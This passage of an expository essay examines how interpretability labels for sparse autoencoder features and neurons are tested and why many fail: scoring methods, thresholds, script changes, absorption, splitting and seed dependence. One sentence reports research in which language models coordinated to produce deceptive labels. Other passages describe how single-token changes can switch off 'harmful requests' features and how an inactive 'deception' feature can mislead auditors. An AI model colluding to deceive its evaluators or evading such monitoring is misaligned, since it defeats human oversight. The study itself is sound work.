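Precision and recall treat a feature as either on or off. OpenAI's 2023 work on GPT-2's neurons introduced a score that also takes account of how strongly a unit activates. A language model reads the label and predicts the activation on each token of some test passages. The simulation score is the Pearson correlation between the predicted activations $s_i$ and the real ones $a_i$, where $\bar{s}$ and $\bar{a}$ are their averages:

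$$r = \frac{\sum_i (a_i - \bar{a})(s_i - \bar{s})}{\sqrt{\sum_i (a_i - \bar{a})^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_i (s_i - \bar{s})^2}}$$

A score of 1 means the predictions rise and fall exactly in step with the feature, and 0 means they are no better than chance. If each passage in the invented example has one activation and one prediction, each either 0 or 1, "horse" scores 0.82 and "horse or cow at dusk" scores 0.79.

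The simulation score still tests only the input claim, because the predicting model isn't shown how the feature affects the output. A low score can also mean that the model misapplied a good label. Dugan and colleagues use a variant in which the model sorts 50 documents into bands by predicted activation. For their most auditable detectors, they kept only features whose labels scored above 0.7.

### Testing the output and the role

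To test the output claim, researchers have to change the feature and see what the model writes. Paulo and colleagues give the model a prompt $x$ and let it continue twice, once normally, producing text $g$, and once with the feature raised, producing text $i$. A second model then judges how probable the label $z$ is as a description of each text. The intervention score is the average difference:

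$$S = \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{i}\big[\log p(z \mid i)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{g}\big[\log p(z \mid g)\big]\Big]$$

If raising the feature takes the probability of "horses" from 0.001 to 0.05, the score is the natural logarithm of 50, or about 3.9. Scores are comparable only between interventions of the same strength, because a strong enough intervention can make any model repeat one word, and that output is easy to label.

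Gur-Arieh and colleagues use a simpler test. They generate one set of texts with the feature raised and two more with other, randomly chosen features raised, then ask a language model which set matches the label. Guessing would be right a third of the time.

The role claim needs a task whose answer depends on the concept. Huang and colleagues use prompts such as "The year after 2023 is", which the model has to complete correctly every time before the test begins. They then use an interchange intervention to give one neuron the value it has for a source prompt, "The year after 2000 is". If that neuron really carries the year, the model should now answer 2001. Writing $y(s)$ for the model's answer to the source prompt $s$, and $y_{f \leftarrow f(s)}(b)$ for its answer to the base prompt $b$ after the swap, the score is the proportion of pairs for which

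$$y_{f \leftarrow f(s)}(b) = y(s)$$

For the horse feature, the prompts might ask for the word for a young horse or a young cow. Copying the feature's value from the horse prompt into the cow prompt should change "calf" to "foal". If it doesn't, that is some evidence against the role claim, but a cow feature may still be active and outweigh the change. The model may also use the horse feature for a different task. Huang and colleagues accept that a label might always succeed on some untried task, and say that each failure should lower our confidence in the label. They also point out that two neurons labeled "numerical values" may do different jobs, one detecting numbers in an early layer and the other comparing them in a later one.

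None of these averages establishes what happened in a particular case. The student who contests an AI-text detector's verdict wants to know whether the verdict would have been different without a certain feature. Joshi and colleagues classify this as a counterfactual question, which needs stronger evidence than an average effect over many prompts.

### Thresholds

Huang and colleagues count any activation above zero. Suppose cows at dusk activate the horse feature only weakly, and a researcher counts only activations above half the maximum. This might leave 500 passages, of which 495 concern horses. The precision of "horse" rises from 0.90 to 0.99, and its recall falls from 0.75 to 0.41. Both results are correct, but for different claims, one about everything that activates the feature and the other about what activates it strongly.

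A high activation threshold doesn't always make a feature's meaning clearer. *Automatic Interpretation of Visual Concepts* (Meissen, Bouzid et al., 2026) gives the example of a feature for pale staining in tissue images. It may activate most strongly on empty slides, which have almost no stain but aren't what a pathologist means by a pale sample.

Whether a label fails can also depend on the unit of text that researchers score. If they score whole passages, a feature that activates only on the comma after a horse's name can pass as a horse feature. Scoring individual tokens would show that it activates only on the comma.

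### The choice of test texts

Features activate rarely, so a random sample of passages would contain very few activations. Researchers often use equal numbers of activating and non-activating passages instead. This saves money, but it can hide that a label is far too broad.

If 10,000 of the 100,000 passages concern animals, including all 1,000 that activate the horse feature, the label "animal" has a recall of only 0.10. But in a test on 100 activating passages and 100 randomly drawn non-activating passages, only about nine of the non-activating passages would concern animals, so the measured recall would be 100/109, or 0.92. "Horse" would then have a lower F1 score than "animal", 0.95 against 0.96, although on the full set its score is much higher, 0.82 against 0.18.

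EleutherAI also concludes that randomly chosen counterexamples are a weak test of whether a label is too broad. A better test includes passages that fit or nearly fit the label, such as passages about donkeys, and checks whether the feature activates on them.

Asking a language model to write test passages from the label has the opposite weakness. Given "horse", the model will write about horses, which is a good way to find horses the feature ignores. But it is unlikely to write about a cow at dusk, so the passages won't reveal what else activates the feature.

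A claim should also name the kind of text it covers. van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, found that scores depended more on choices such as the source and random draw of the texts than on the design of the autoencoder. They add that a label which does well on one source and badly on another may belong to a specialised feature, in which case the lower score is not due to chance. The language of the text matters too. A feature labelled "horse" should activate on a Russian sentence about horses if the label means the animal, but need not if it means the English word. For labels that describe content, *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) counts how often the feature fails to activate when the same content appears in other words, languages or scripts.

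### Vague labels

All these calculations assume that someone can tell which passages fit the label. Huang and colleagues report that more than 30 per cent of OpenAI's neuron explanations contain the phrase "related to", as in "mentions of pizza and related food items". This label might cover all Italian food or only the ingredients of pizza. Another common form is a general term followed by a specific one, such as "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods", which doesn't make clear whether a question mark should activate the neuron.

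A vague label is hard to refute. If 3,000 of the invented passages are "related to horses" in a broad sense that includes saddles and jockeys, and the feature ignores the passages added by that broad sense, the label's recall is 0.30. A defender can then say that "related to" never included saddles, which brings the recall back up to 0.75. Huang and colleagues suggest that a programming language might be better than English for writing explanations. This would work well for "words containing 'coff'", but nobody can write a short program that recognises every passage about horses.

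An easier remedy is to decide how to count doubtful cases before looking at the results. For the horse feature, a researcher could write: "In English news and fiction, at least 85 per cent of passages that activate this feature above a tenth of its maximum activation are about horses, and at least 70 per cent of passages about horses activate it that strongly. Passages about saddles or jockeys count only if they also mention a horse." If only 60 per cent of the strongly activating passages in a large new sample from the same sources are about horses, the claim is false, and nobody can rescue it by broadening "horse" afterwards to include cows.

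## What tests of labels have found

Researchers have tested labels in several ways since 2021, and many labels fail as claims about which inputs activate a feature. Someone who thinks labels can only be revised, never false, can reply to each failure that the label had a narrower or looser meaning all along. We can test this reply by asking whether someone who read the label that way would have predicted the result.

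### Early tests on neurons

In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) tried to interpret neurons in BERT's last layer by collecting the ten sentences that activated each one most strongly. In questions from the website Quora, the top sentences for neuron 221 were questions about the meaning of songs. In passages from Wikipedia, they began with a date and described an event. In novels, they described people taking documents, business cards and walkie-talkies out of bags and pockets. Someone who saw only one of these sets could have labelled the neuron confidently.

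Two annotators looked for a pattern in sets of ten sentences. Both found one in 80 per cent of the sets that most strongly activated a neuron in BERT, compared with 14 per cent of randomly drawn sets. Across four collections of text, the average neuron had 2.5 distinct patterns. But the annotators also found patterns in 82 per cent of the sets from random directions, which nobody had reason to think the network used. BERT places similar sentences close together, so the sentences furthest along almost any direction tend to resemble one another. A coherent set of top examples is therefore weak evidence that a direction represents anything.

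If the label "meanings of songs" is about English text in general, its input claim fails. A defender of the label could say that Wikipedia contains few questions about songs, so the neuron's top sentences there had to be about something else. Bolukbasi and colleagues found that the activation ranges of the top ten sentences overlapped for 38 per cent of the pairs of collections. In those cases the unrelated sentences activated the neuron about as strongly, so the defence is weak, but it could still hold for the other pairs. The label may only ever have described questions on Quora, but then it would have implied nothing about Wikipedia, and nobody would have predicted the dates there from it.

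In 2023 Steven Bills and colleagues at OpenAI published GPT-4's labels for the neurons of GPT-2, with a simulation score for each. Only about 1,700 labels scored 0.8 or more, and Huang and colleagues picked 300 of these at random. For each label, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fit it and use each in a sentence. They also searched a large body of text for tokens that activated the neuron, and had GPT-3.5 judge whether those tokens fit the label.

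On average, the labels fit only half of the activations, and the neurons activated on only 64 per cent of the cases that fit their labels. A neuron labelled "days of the week" activated on "Wednesday" in one sentence but not on "Thursday" in another. The tested labels were among those with the highest simulation scores, and within the sample, labels with higher scores did no better.

Huang and colleagues explain why a bad label can score well. OpenAI calculated each score from ten texts, five that activated the neuron strongly and five drawn at random. Suppose a neuron activates only on "2000", but its label is "the years 2000 and 2001". The mistake can show up only if one of the random texts contains "2001". If one text in a thousand does, the chance of this is

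$$1 - (1 - 0.001)^5 \approx 0.005$$

or about one in 200.

If the label "days of the week" is read to mean only that some days activate the neuron, it gives no reason to expect the actual result, because it would be equally true of a neuron that activated on "Thursday" and not on "Wednesday".

Huang and colleagues also tested the role claim with interchange interventions and found no evidence that the neurons carried the concepts in their labels. They suspect that networks spread important structure over many neurons. If so, this result counts against labels for single neurons but not necessarily against labels for autoencoder features.

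### The same sentence in two alphabets

Serbian uses both the Latin and Cyrillic alphabets, and converting a sentence from one to the other letter by letter changes every token but none of the words. Karne (2026), in *One Language, Two Scripts*, tested Google's Gemma models this way and found that a sentence activates largely the same features in both scripts. Many features must therefore respond to more than spelling.

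In a second paper, *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, Karne tested whether the labels hold up as well as the features do. The test used 300 sentences from news, children's books and travel guides, in English, Russian and both forms of Serbian. In Gemma 3 27B, a sentence activated about 22 features at one middle layer. For sets of that size, the average overlaps work out to about 19 shared features for the two Serbian versions of a sentence, about 12 for an English sentence and its Russian paraphrase, and about 5 for unrelated English and Russian sentences.

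Karne then selected features that were active on both an English sentence and its Russian paraphrase, and whose labels described subject matter rather than spelling or grammar. Claude Sonnet had written the labels, which came from Neuronpedia, a public database of features. If such a label is right, the feature should also be active when the same content appears in other words or in Serbian. The table gives the percentage of cases in which the feature was not active.

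| Layer | English, reworded | Russian, reworded | Serbian, Latin script | Serbian, Cyrillic script |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 14.8 | 16.6 | 20.8 | 21.3 |
| 31 | 9.2 | 13.7 | 20.4 | 22.6 |
| 40 | 9.1 | 15.6 | 22.2 | 25.9 |
| 53 | 7.3 | 15.4 | 25.6 | 34.6 |

A feature in layer 40 labeled "border" was active on a sentence about a bridge between Brazil and French Guiana when the sentence was in English, Russian or Latin-script Serbian, but not when it was in Cyrillic-script Serbian. The input claim fails here because the label names a subject and the feature was inactive on some text about that subject.

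The comparison between languages is less reliable than the comparison between scripts. Karne chose features that were active in English and Russian, which gives those languages an advantage over Serbian. Karne also recorded activations only at the last token of each sentence, so a feature counted as inactive may have been active earlier. Word order, which differs between languages, could also affect which features are active at the end. Neither problem favours one Serbian script over the other, because the words and their order are the same in both. At layer 53, the features were counted as inactive on Cyrillic 1.35 times as often as on Latin (95 per cent confidence interval 1.23 to 1.48). The corresponding ratio was 1.33 in the 12-billion-parameter version of the model and 1.18 in the 1-billion-parameter version.

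Karne also checked 60 of the misses by hand. In 92 per cent of them, the label fit the feature's top examples at least partly, but the concept in the label was present, even partly, in only 58 per cent of the sentences that the feature had missed. In the other cases, the label gave no reason to expect activation on the Serbian sentence, but the feature was active on the English and Russian versions, which don't contain the concept either. An "emergency preparedness" feature, for example, was active on a sentence about negotiators and prisoners' demands. Every miss in the sample therefore counts against its label, either because the feature ignores part of what the label covers or because it responds to something else. The sample is small, and Karne was the only judge and could see which script each case came from.

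The view that labels are only revised, never false, is easier to defend here than with the neurons. "Border" may always have meant "border, in the forms of language that the model has seen most". Someone who understood the label that way would have predicted roughly this result, because English makes up over 40 per cent of web pages, Russian 6 or 7 per cent and Serbian less than 0.3 per cent, and Serbian text online is more often in Latin script than Cyrillic. Karne recommends reading labels as claims about a feature's best-represented inputs.

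However, nothing in the database suggests this restriction. The restricted and unrestricted labels also imply different results for Cyrillic sentences that nobody has tested yet. A moderator who uses a "violent content" feature to screen Cyrillic posts would expect it to work as well as it does in English if the label is unrestricted, and to miss more if it is restricted. Adding the restriction therefore corrects what most readers would have thought the label meant.

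### One label on 101 features

A label can pass every test of accuracy even if an auditor cannot tell from it which feature it belongs to. In *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, Jordan McCann examined 722 features from two small language models, Gemma 2 2B and Pythia 70M. Human experts had labelled them for an earlier project, using only 235 different labels. About 82 per cent of the features shared a label with at least one other, and 101 were labelled "plural nouns".

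McCann calculates how far a label narrows down the choice of feature. If $n_a$ of the $N$ features have label $a$, the average uncertainty that remains after reading a label, in bits, is

$$H = \sum_a \frac{n_a}{N}\,\log_2 n_a$$

Identifying one feature among 722 takes 9.5 bits of information. Reading the label reduces this to 2.85 bits, about the uncertainty of a choice among seven equally likely features.

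McCann compared only the labels, not the features' activations, so this is not direct evidence that any input, output or role claim is false. But if "plural nouns" means that a feature activates on all plural nouns and nothing else, which is how Huang and colleagues read labels, then all 101 features must activate on the same words. The experts noted that some of them activate in algebra and others in scientific text, so on that reading some of the labels are false. If the label means only that the words that activate the feature are plural nouns, all 101 labels could be true.

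A researcher who changes one of these labels to "plural nouns in algebra" may therefore be adding detail to a true description. The new label implies that the feature ignores plural nouns in a recipe, while the old one, read loosely, implied nothing about recipes. The change is then a revision. It would be a correction only if the experts had meant the strict claim, and the wording of the labels doesn't show which they meant. The same collection includes "promotes plural verbs", which is a claim about the feature's effect on the model's output, so readers also have to work out from the wording what kind of claim each label makes.

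The usual scores can't detect shared labels because they test each feature separately. McCann suggests giving a language model the label and two texts, one that activates only this feature and one that activates only a similar feature, and asking which text fits the label better. If the label fits both features equally well, the model will be right about half the time. McCann's other suggestion, which takes less computation, is to divide a label's score by the number of features that share it. A labeller could easily evade this by writing "nouns in the plural" for some of the 101 features, which would add no information about them.

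### Changing one token

Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*, changed or added a single token in short texts and recorded which features were active afterwards. They used Gemma 2 and Llama 3 models with autoencoders published by other researchers. The most disruptive token they found usually changed the set of active features a great deal. They could also switch off features whose labels looked clear and consistent.

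The models' own activations still contained information about the concepts. Li and colleagues trained probes on these activations to detect whether a text was harmful, positive, or about business or the arts. The probes missed the concept at most 4.5 percentage points more often after the changes than before. A model's activations can therefore contain the information that a request is harmful even when a feature labeled as detecting harmful requests is inactive. Similarly, an auditor who finds a "deception" feature inactive can't rule out from that alone that the model represents deception in some other way.

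It is less clear that the labels failed, because a claim about ordinary English doesn't have to hold for texts designed to defeat the feature. Li and colleagues therefore ran a gentler test, in which a language model replaced one word with a synonym. The overlap in active features fell by about 30 per cent, but none of the individual features they tracked switched on or off. Those were the most and least active features for each text, so they were probably the hardest to switch.

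We should also expect some turnover even if the labels are accurate. A feature for "words containing 'coff'" should become inactive when "espresso" replaces "coffee". The 30 per cent figure covers features of every kind, so we can't tell from it how many labels about meaning failed.

Someone could defend the label "harmful requests" by saying that it never covered harmful requests containing certain odd tokens. Until they can say which tokens, their version is like the list of 100 passages in the invented horse example, because it fits the recorded failures but doesn't help predict how the feature will respond to the next altered text. If they could describe the tokens, they would have discovered something about the feature that couldn't have been inferred from the old label.

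### When scores and experts disagree

A label can do well on one test and badly on another. Kim and colleagues took all 16,384 features from one layer of Gemma 2 9B, collected labels from three language models for each, and scored every label in three ways:

- **Detection:** a language model uses the label to pick out the passages that activate the feature.
- **Fuzzing:** a language model sees passages with some tokens marked and judges whether the marks are on the activating tokens.
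- **Embedding:** a program measures whether the label is closer in meaning to passages that activate the feature than to passages that don't.

For the feature that activates only on the comma after a horse's name, the label "horses" would get a high detection score and a low fuzzing score. Both scores are right, because the label correctly describes the passages but not the tokens the feature activates on. Kim and colleagues similarly interpret this pattern as a sign that the labeller found the topic but missed which tokens mattered. Disagreement between scores is therefore a reason to check whether the label is meant to describe passages or tokens, but it doesn't imply that there is no fact about the feature.

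Three interpretability researchers then spent about two hours each judging the labels. Each assigned 85 to 106 features to a final category by hand, and a classifier extended those judgments to the rest. By this count, 45 to 51 per cent of the features had labels that described them well. Of the other features, 84 to 89 per cent activated on passages in which the experts could see no coherent pattern. For those features, no short label would make the input claim true except one that described the lack of a pattern.

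These percentages are rough. To check them, one of the paper's authors judged, with help from Claude Opus 4.8, the 233 features that at least one expert had categorised by hand. Kim and colleagues measured agreement with the author's judgments by macro-F1, the average F1 score across the five categories. The experts' hand judgments scored between 0.60 and 0.65, but the classifier's extensions of them scored below 0.30. A method that used only the automatic scores reached 0.36 overall, compared with 0.62 for the three experts combined. It also accepted the labels of 58 per cent of the features the author judged to have no coherent pattern.

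The experts agreed with one another only moderately, and they differed mainly in how strict they were. One might accept a label that fits 16 of 20 examples while another rejects it. This gives some support to the view that labels are only revised, because two such experts could agree on every fact about the feature but mean different things by "well explained". If so, they would disagree less if they settled on a threshold beforehand, which would be easy to test.

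One expert at first rejected the description "missing" for feature 10361 because few of the examples seemed to match. The expert accepted it after noticing that some examples expressed absence in other words, such as "citation omitted". The expert had probably overlooked part of the evidence rather than adopted a new concept of missing things.

### Image features with known answers

When a label scores badly, the label may be wrong, the model using it may have misapplied it, or the feature may have no describable pattern. Meissen and colleagues tested features of image models in a way that helps separate these possibilities. GPT-4.1 wrote a label for each feature from example images, then used the label to predict whether the feature would activate on each of up to 200 new images. The images were computer-generated faces, tissue samples and satellite pictures.

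Labels for autoencoder features reached average F1 scores of about 65 to 71 per cent with the better ways of choosing examples, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. More examples helped, and on the faces the average rose from 48 per cent with one example to 61 per cent with 24. No single way of choosing and arranging the images worked best for all three kinds.

The computer-generated faces come with a record of each face's attributes. Meissen and colleagues used these records to train a direction to detect each attribute, then had GPT-4.1 label the directions without telling it which attributes they detected. Its labels scored 85.2 per cent, compared with 88.2 per cent for the attributes' real names. So the labelling procedure works nearly as well as it can when a direction corresponds to something nameable. The lower scores for autoencoder features are therefore probably due in large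 part to the features, although attributes of faces may be unusually easy to name.

The real names didn't score 100 per cent because the directions detect the attributes imperfectly. Suppose the direction for glasses activates on a face without glasses. We have good reason to call this the direction's mistake and keep the label, because somebody chose glasses as what the direction should detect. That choice plays the same role as Diedre's teacher in the kangaroo example. An autoencoder feature might activate on exactly the same images, but nobody trained it to detect glasses, so we would need another reason to call the same activation a mistake.

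### Whether features have ground-truth labels

Outside such special cases, there is no list of correct labels, but that doesn't mean that a label can't be wrong. Nobody knows how many horses there were in Normandy in 1700, but there was some number, and an estimate of twelve would be wrong. Kim and colleagues are right that autoencoder features lack ground-truth explanations, but it doesn't follow, as they say it does, that there is no objective standard for checking the labels.

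Researchers can usually check an input claim by running the model. The "border" feature was inactive on the Cyrillic sentence about the bridge, and would have been even if nobody had checked. Researchers can check a claim such as "at least 85 per cent of the passages that activate this feature are about horses" by counting, once they have specified the texts, the threshold and what counts as being about horses. Output and role claims take more work to check, but they too predict what will happen when someone changes the feature.

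Many features quite likely have no single best label, because a short label that fits most activations and a longer one that fits nearly all of them are useful for different purposes. But a feature can have several acceptable labels and still have many false ones. For example, "references to coffee" is a bad label for the layer 29 feature in Llama 3.1 if it has to cover "coffin", even though there may be no best label for that feature.

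The complaint is most plausible for claims about what a feature represents, rather than what activates it or what it does. Neither teleosemantics nor causal abstraction settles whether there is always a fact about this, such as whether a feature represents horses or horse-shaped outlines. But that doubt affects only the choice between descriptions that fit all the evidence, and most of the failures in these studies involve labels that don't fit the evidence.

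Errors in labels are harder to notice without an answer key, especially when language models both write and grade the labels. Kim and colleagues cite research in which language models coordinated to produce deceptive labels. A good score also doesn't show that a label names a concept the model has learned. McCann cites a finding by Heap and colleagues (2025) that label scores are similar for autoencoders trained on real language models and those trained on models with random weights. The labels for the random models may be true as claims about inputs, but those models haven't learned any concepts.

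Kim and colleagues use agreement among several labellers, scores and experts in place of an answer key. Agreement is useful evidence, but it doesn't make a label true. Three language models that see the same ten snippets about coffee shops might all write "references to coffee" for a feature that responds to the letters "coff". The feature's response to a passage about a coffin would be evidence against all three labels.

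## Telling a wrong label from a misfiring feature

A counterexample counts against a label only if the feature was working properly when it activated. When a feature labelled "horse" activates on a cow at night, the label may be wrong, the model may have mistaken the cow for a horse, or the autoencoder may have isolated the feature badly.

| Diagnosis | What has happened | What would favour it |
|---|---|---|
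| The label is too narrow | The feature correctly tracks something wider than horses | Other large animals in the dark activate it too, and the model doesn't go on to treat them as horses |
| The model has mistaken the cow for a horse | The feature represents horses, and the model is wrong about this animal | The model goes on to expect a mane or a foal |
| The feature is polysemantic | It responds to horses and, separately, to something unrelated in the picture | The unrelated thing activates it with no animal present |
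| The feature was badly cut out of the network | The autoencoder has mixed up or left out part of what the model represents | A probe trained directly on the model's activations finds a cow and no horse |

A researcher who has only pictures of horses and of cows at night can't tell whether the label is too narrow or the feature is polysemantic, but other pictures help. If the feature tracks large animals with indistinct outlines, it should also activate on donkeys and deer in the dark. If it responds to horses and also to moonlight on grass, it should activate on an empty moonlit field but not on a donkey in a dark stable.

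### Why correlations can't settle it

It is harder to decide whether the label is too narrow or the model has made a mistake. *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)*, a LessWrong dialogue between Steve and John, argues that most interpretability methods can't distinguish these cases because they rely on correlation. Steve illustrates this disjunction problem with a neuron that activates on pictures of the actress Halle Berry and also on a picture of an impersonator. John imagines a network that removes noise from images. When the network is given a picture of a cow at night, its horse direction activates, and it cleans up the picture as though it showed a horse.

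John points out that researchers usually look for a direction that activates if and only if horses are involved. If the model is sometimes wrong about horses, its real horse direction will fail that test. Researchers might then reject the right direction, or keep it and call it polysemantic.

The argument is correct about these two diagnoses, because both imply the same list of activating pictures, so a longer list can't help us choose between them. John and Steve suggest asking what training optimised the direction to do, which is the approach of teleosemantics (see "Theories that let only some uses fix meaning").

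One commenter doubts that the problem matters for safety, arguing that if the mistake is in the model, the model will act on it, and a description that covers its behaviour is good enough. But a wrong label and a misfiring feature can imply different behaviour in new situations. A model that represents the cow as a horse may try to saddle it, while one that represents it as "horse or cow" may wait for more light.

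### Testing what the model expects next

Another commenter turns this difference into a test, counting activation on the cow as a mistake if and only if it leads to bad predictions. We normally judge whether people have taken an animal for a horse by what they expect to see in better light, or how they expect it to react to a carrot. Suppose an observer is about to see the animal by torchlight. If the observer thinks brown fur and black-and-white spots are equally likely, "horse or cow at night" may accurately describe what the state means. If the observer confidently expects a horse and the torch reveals a cow, the observer was wrong.

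The commenter prefers this test to one based on what a state was selected for, because people can be right or wrong about things that never affected their ancestors' survival, such as whether a light in the sky is a star or a comet. A researcher can also check the prediction without first deciding what the state means, because the torch shows the colour of the animal's coat either way.

John's image-cleaning network would suit an experiment of this kind, because restoring a dark picture is much like shining a torch on it:

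1. Researchers take daylight photographs of cows and make dark, noisy copies, keeping those that activate the horse feature.
2. The network restores each copy many times, starting from different random noise, and the researchers count how often the result has a mane or horns.
3. They repeat this with the horse feature suppressed, to find out whether the feature contributed to the result.

Suppose half of the dark pictures that activated the feature in training showed horses. If the network now restores the same cow as a horse about half the time, it treats the activation as compatible with either animal, and the label "horse" is too narrow. If it restores the cow as a horse nearly every time, but much less often when the feature is suppressed, the network has misidentified the cow as a horse.

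A similar test for a language model could use a story set on a farm that keeps only cattle. The narrator sees a large animal in a dark field, and the model completes the sentence "In the torchlight I saw that its coat was". Because the model is predicting the narrator's words, a narrator who tends to mistake cows for horses may lead it to predict "chestnut" even if it correctly represents the animal as a cow. The test therefore needs a narrator with no reason to misidentify the animal.

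The experiment is inconclusive in several situations, such as when nearly all the dark pictures in training showed horses. If 95 per cent did, a network that treated the activation as "horse or cow at night" should still predict a horse 95 per cent of the time, which is hard to distinguish from simply predicting a horse. Adding cows to the test set won't help, because the network learned that proportion in training.

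The result is also unclear if the horse feature activates and the network restores a cow anyway. A third commenter on the dialogue notes that later circuitry may catch a detector's errors, so the feature may have been wrong and then corrected. Alternatively, it may never have meant only horses. If suppressing the feature changes nothing, the test provides no evidence about it, since the network may have relied on other features. An image classifier that outputs only the name of an animal makes no further predictions to check.

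Even a confident restoration as a horse doesn't show where the mistake happened. The feature might correctly represent "horse or cow at night", and later layers might wrongly narrow that to "horse" (see "Error judged by a network's own causal structure"). The commenter's test rules this out by definition, because it equates a state's meaning with the predictions it leads to. That seems reasonable if later layers always use the feature to predict a horse, since the network then never uses the wider meaning. If some later layers use it to predict horses and others to predict livestock in general, the feature may have no single meaning for the test to find.

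### Errors introduced by the autoencoder

The discussion so far has assumed that the feature represents something in the model. The third commenter also distinguishes misrepresentation from mismeasurement. If a "cat" feature activates on raccoons, the model's own cat detector may also activate on them (misrepresentation), or the activation may be a by-product of how the autoencoder was trained (mismeasurement).

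One possible source of such by-products is how an encoder calculates activations. It scores each feature by comparing the model's activation vector with that feature's encoder direction, which overlaps with the directions of other features. Costa and Tolooshams (2026) call the resulting contributions "cross-talk" in *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*. In an invented example, the model's activation on the cow consists of a "large animal" direction at strength 4 and a "night" direction at strength 3, with no horse direction. If the horse feature's encoder direction overlaps with these by 0.3 and 0.2, they add 1.2 and 0.6 to its score. With a constant offset of −1.5, the score is 0.3, which is above zero, so the horse feature activates.

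In that case the model didn't represent the cow as a horse, so widening the label to "horse or cow at night" would accurately describe the autoencoder but not the model. Researchers could check by training a probe to detect horses directly from the model's activations. If the probe detects no horse and the model responds as it normally does to cows, the error is probably in the autoencoder. The probe alone isn't decisive, because it may pick up information that the model doesn't use.

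### Absorption

An autoencoder can also learn a feature that doesn't activate on some inputs its label fits. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) studied features that seemed to detect the first letter of a word in Gemma 2 2B. Feature 6510 in one layer-3 dictionary looked like a "starts with S" feature, with an F1 score of 0.81. But it didn't activate on "short", although the model could spell the word and a probe could detect the S from the model's activations.

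Another feature, 1085, activated instead. It responds to variants of "short", and its direction is only slightly aligned with the probe's "starts with S" direction, about a fifth as much as feature 6510's is. But it was about five times as active on "short" as feature 6510 usually is on S words, so it added a similar amount of that direction. Switching off feature 1085 greatly weakened the model's preference for the right letter. After Chanin and colleagues removed the "starts with S" part of the feature's direction, switching it off had little effect. The "short" feature had therefore absorbed the information about the letter.

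The sparsity penalty rewards this arrangement. Let $w_1$ be the direction for "starts with S" and $w_2$ the direction for "short", both of length 1 and at right angles. On the word "short", the model's activation is their sum, and an autoencoder can rebuild it in two ways:

$$1\cdot w_1 + 1\cdot w_2 \;=\; \sqrt{2}\cdot\frac{w_1 + w_2}{\sqrt{2}}$$

On the left, two features are each active at strength 1, giving a penalty of 2. On the right, one combined feature is active at strength 1.41, giving a penalty of 1.41. The reconstruction is perfect in both cases, so training favours the combined feature, and the general one stops activating on "short". Chanin and colleagues trained a small autoencoder on artificial data with four known features. It recovered all four when they occurred independently, but absorption appeared when one of them occurred only together with another.

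Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model autoencoder they tested, including hundreds made by others. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, gives average absorption rates of up to about 35 per cent, which rise with the size and sparsity of the dictionary. Chanin and colleagues think their measure underestimates absorption, because it ignores cases where several features share the absorbed information or where the general feature still activates weakly. However, the review points out that the rates depend on directions that researchers trained probes to find, which may not be the model's own units.

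Suppose a researcher changes the label of feature 6510 to "starts with S, except 'short'". The old label was false as a claim about all the inputs that activate the feature, and the new one is more accurate. But the new label doesn't imply that the model fails to represent the S in "short", because it describes only one of several features that represent information about S.

Absorption can also lead an auditor to misread an inactive "deception" feature. If a common kind of deception has its own feature, the general feature may not activate on that kind.

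### Splitting

A larger dictionary can split a broad feature into narrower ones. In one dictionary, Bricken and colleagues found a feature for base64, a way of writing data as letters and digits. In a larger dictionary, they found separate features that responded to the letters, the digits and encoded ordinary text. Chanin and colleagues similarly found one feature for words beginning with a lowercase "l" and another for those beginning with a capital "L".

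If a feature splits and a researcher replaces the label "base64" with "digits in base64", the new label doesn't correct the old one, because the labels belong to different features and both can be true. To confirm a split, the researcher can check whether the new features together activate on what the old one did, with little overlap between them. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) defines splitting in roughly this way.

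Chanin and colleagues don't think splitting is necessarily a problem, since the narrower features are still easy to identify. But *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) warns that a "punctuation marks" feature may split into commas, full stops and question marks and leave no feature for punctuation in general, even if that is the category the model uses. The narrow labels would then be accurate but together would give a misleading picture of the model.

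A larger dictionary may also combine features. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with three colours and three shapes. A small dictionary can have six features, one for each colour and each shape, and a blue square activates two of them. A larger one can have nine features, one for each combination. The sparsity penalty favours these nine because a blue square then activates only one.

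Leask and colleagues compared eight GPT-2 dictionaries, ranging from 768 to 98,304 features, by moving features from larger dictionaries into smaller ones. Some features improved the smaller dictionary's reconstruction, so it had been missing information. Others repeated information it already had, and some of these resembled several of its features at once. They also trained one autoencoder on the feature directions of another, and it split an "Einstein" feature into parts such as "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person".

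So a "large animal at night" feature in a new dictionary may combine an old "large animal" feature with an old "night" feature. Its label may not describe any single old feature, and so may not be a corrected version of "horse", even if the new feature activates on the cow where the old horse feature used to.

### Different dictionaries from the same data

Even dictionaries of the same size can differ, because training starts from random weights that depend on a number called the seed. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, changed only the seed and matched each feature in one dictionary with its best counterpart in another. They called a feature shared if both its encoder and decoder directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with those of the same counterpart. Only 30 per cent of features were shared between dictionaries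 of about 131,000 features from Llama 3 8B, and 42 per cent between smaller dictionaries from Pythia 160M. When they compared nine of the Pythia dictionaries, about 35 per cent of features appeared in only one of them.

A feature's absence from a second dictionary doesn't make its label false. One Pythia feature had the label "abbreviated country name in United States Supreme Court case citations", which scored 0.865 out of 1 for identifying the passages that activate the feature. The label is a good description of that feature, even though the feature's counterpart in the second dictionary was almost unrelated.

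Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) report more reassuring results in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 autoencoders, each with 16,384 features, on one layer of GPT-2. On average, a feature reappeared in another run about 75 per cent of the time. About 52 per cent of features reappeared in nearly every run and 10 per cent in almost none. These figures aren't directly comparable with Paulo and Belrose's, because Gerasimov and colleagues compared only decoder directions, studied a different model and used autoencoders with fewer features.

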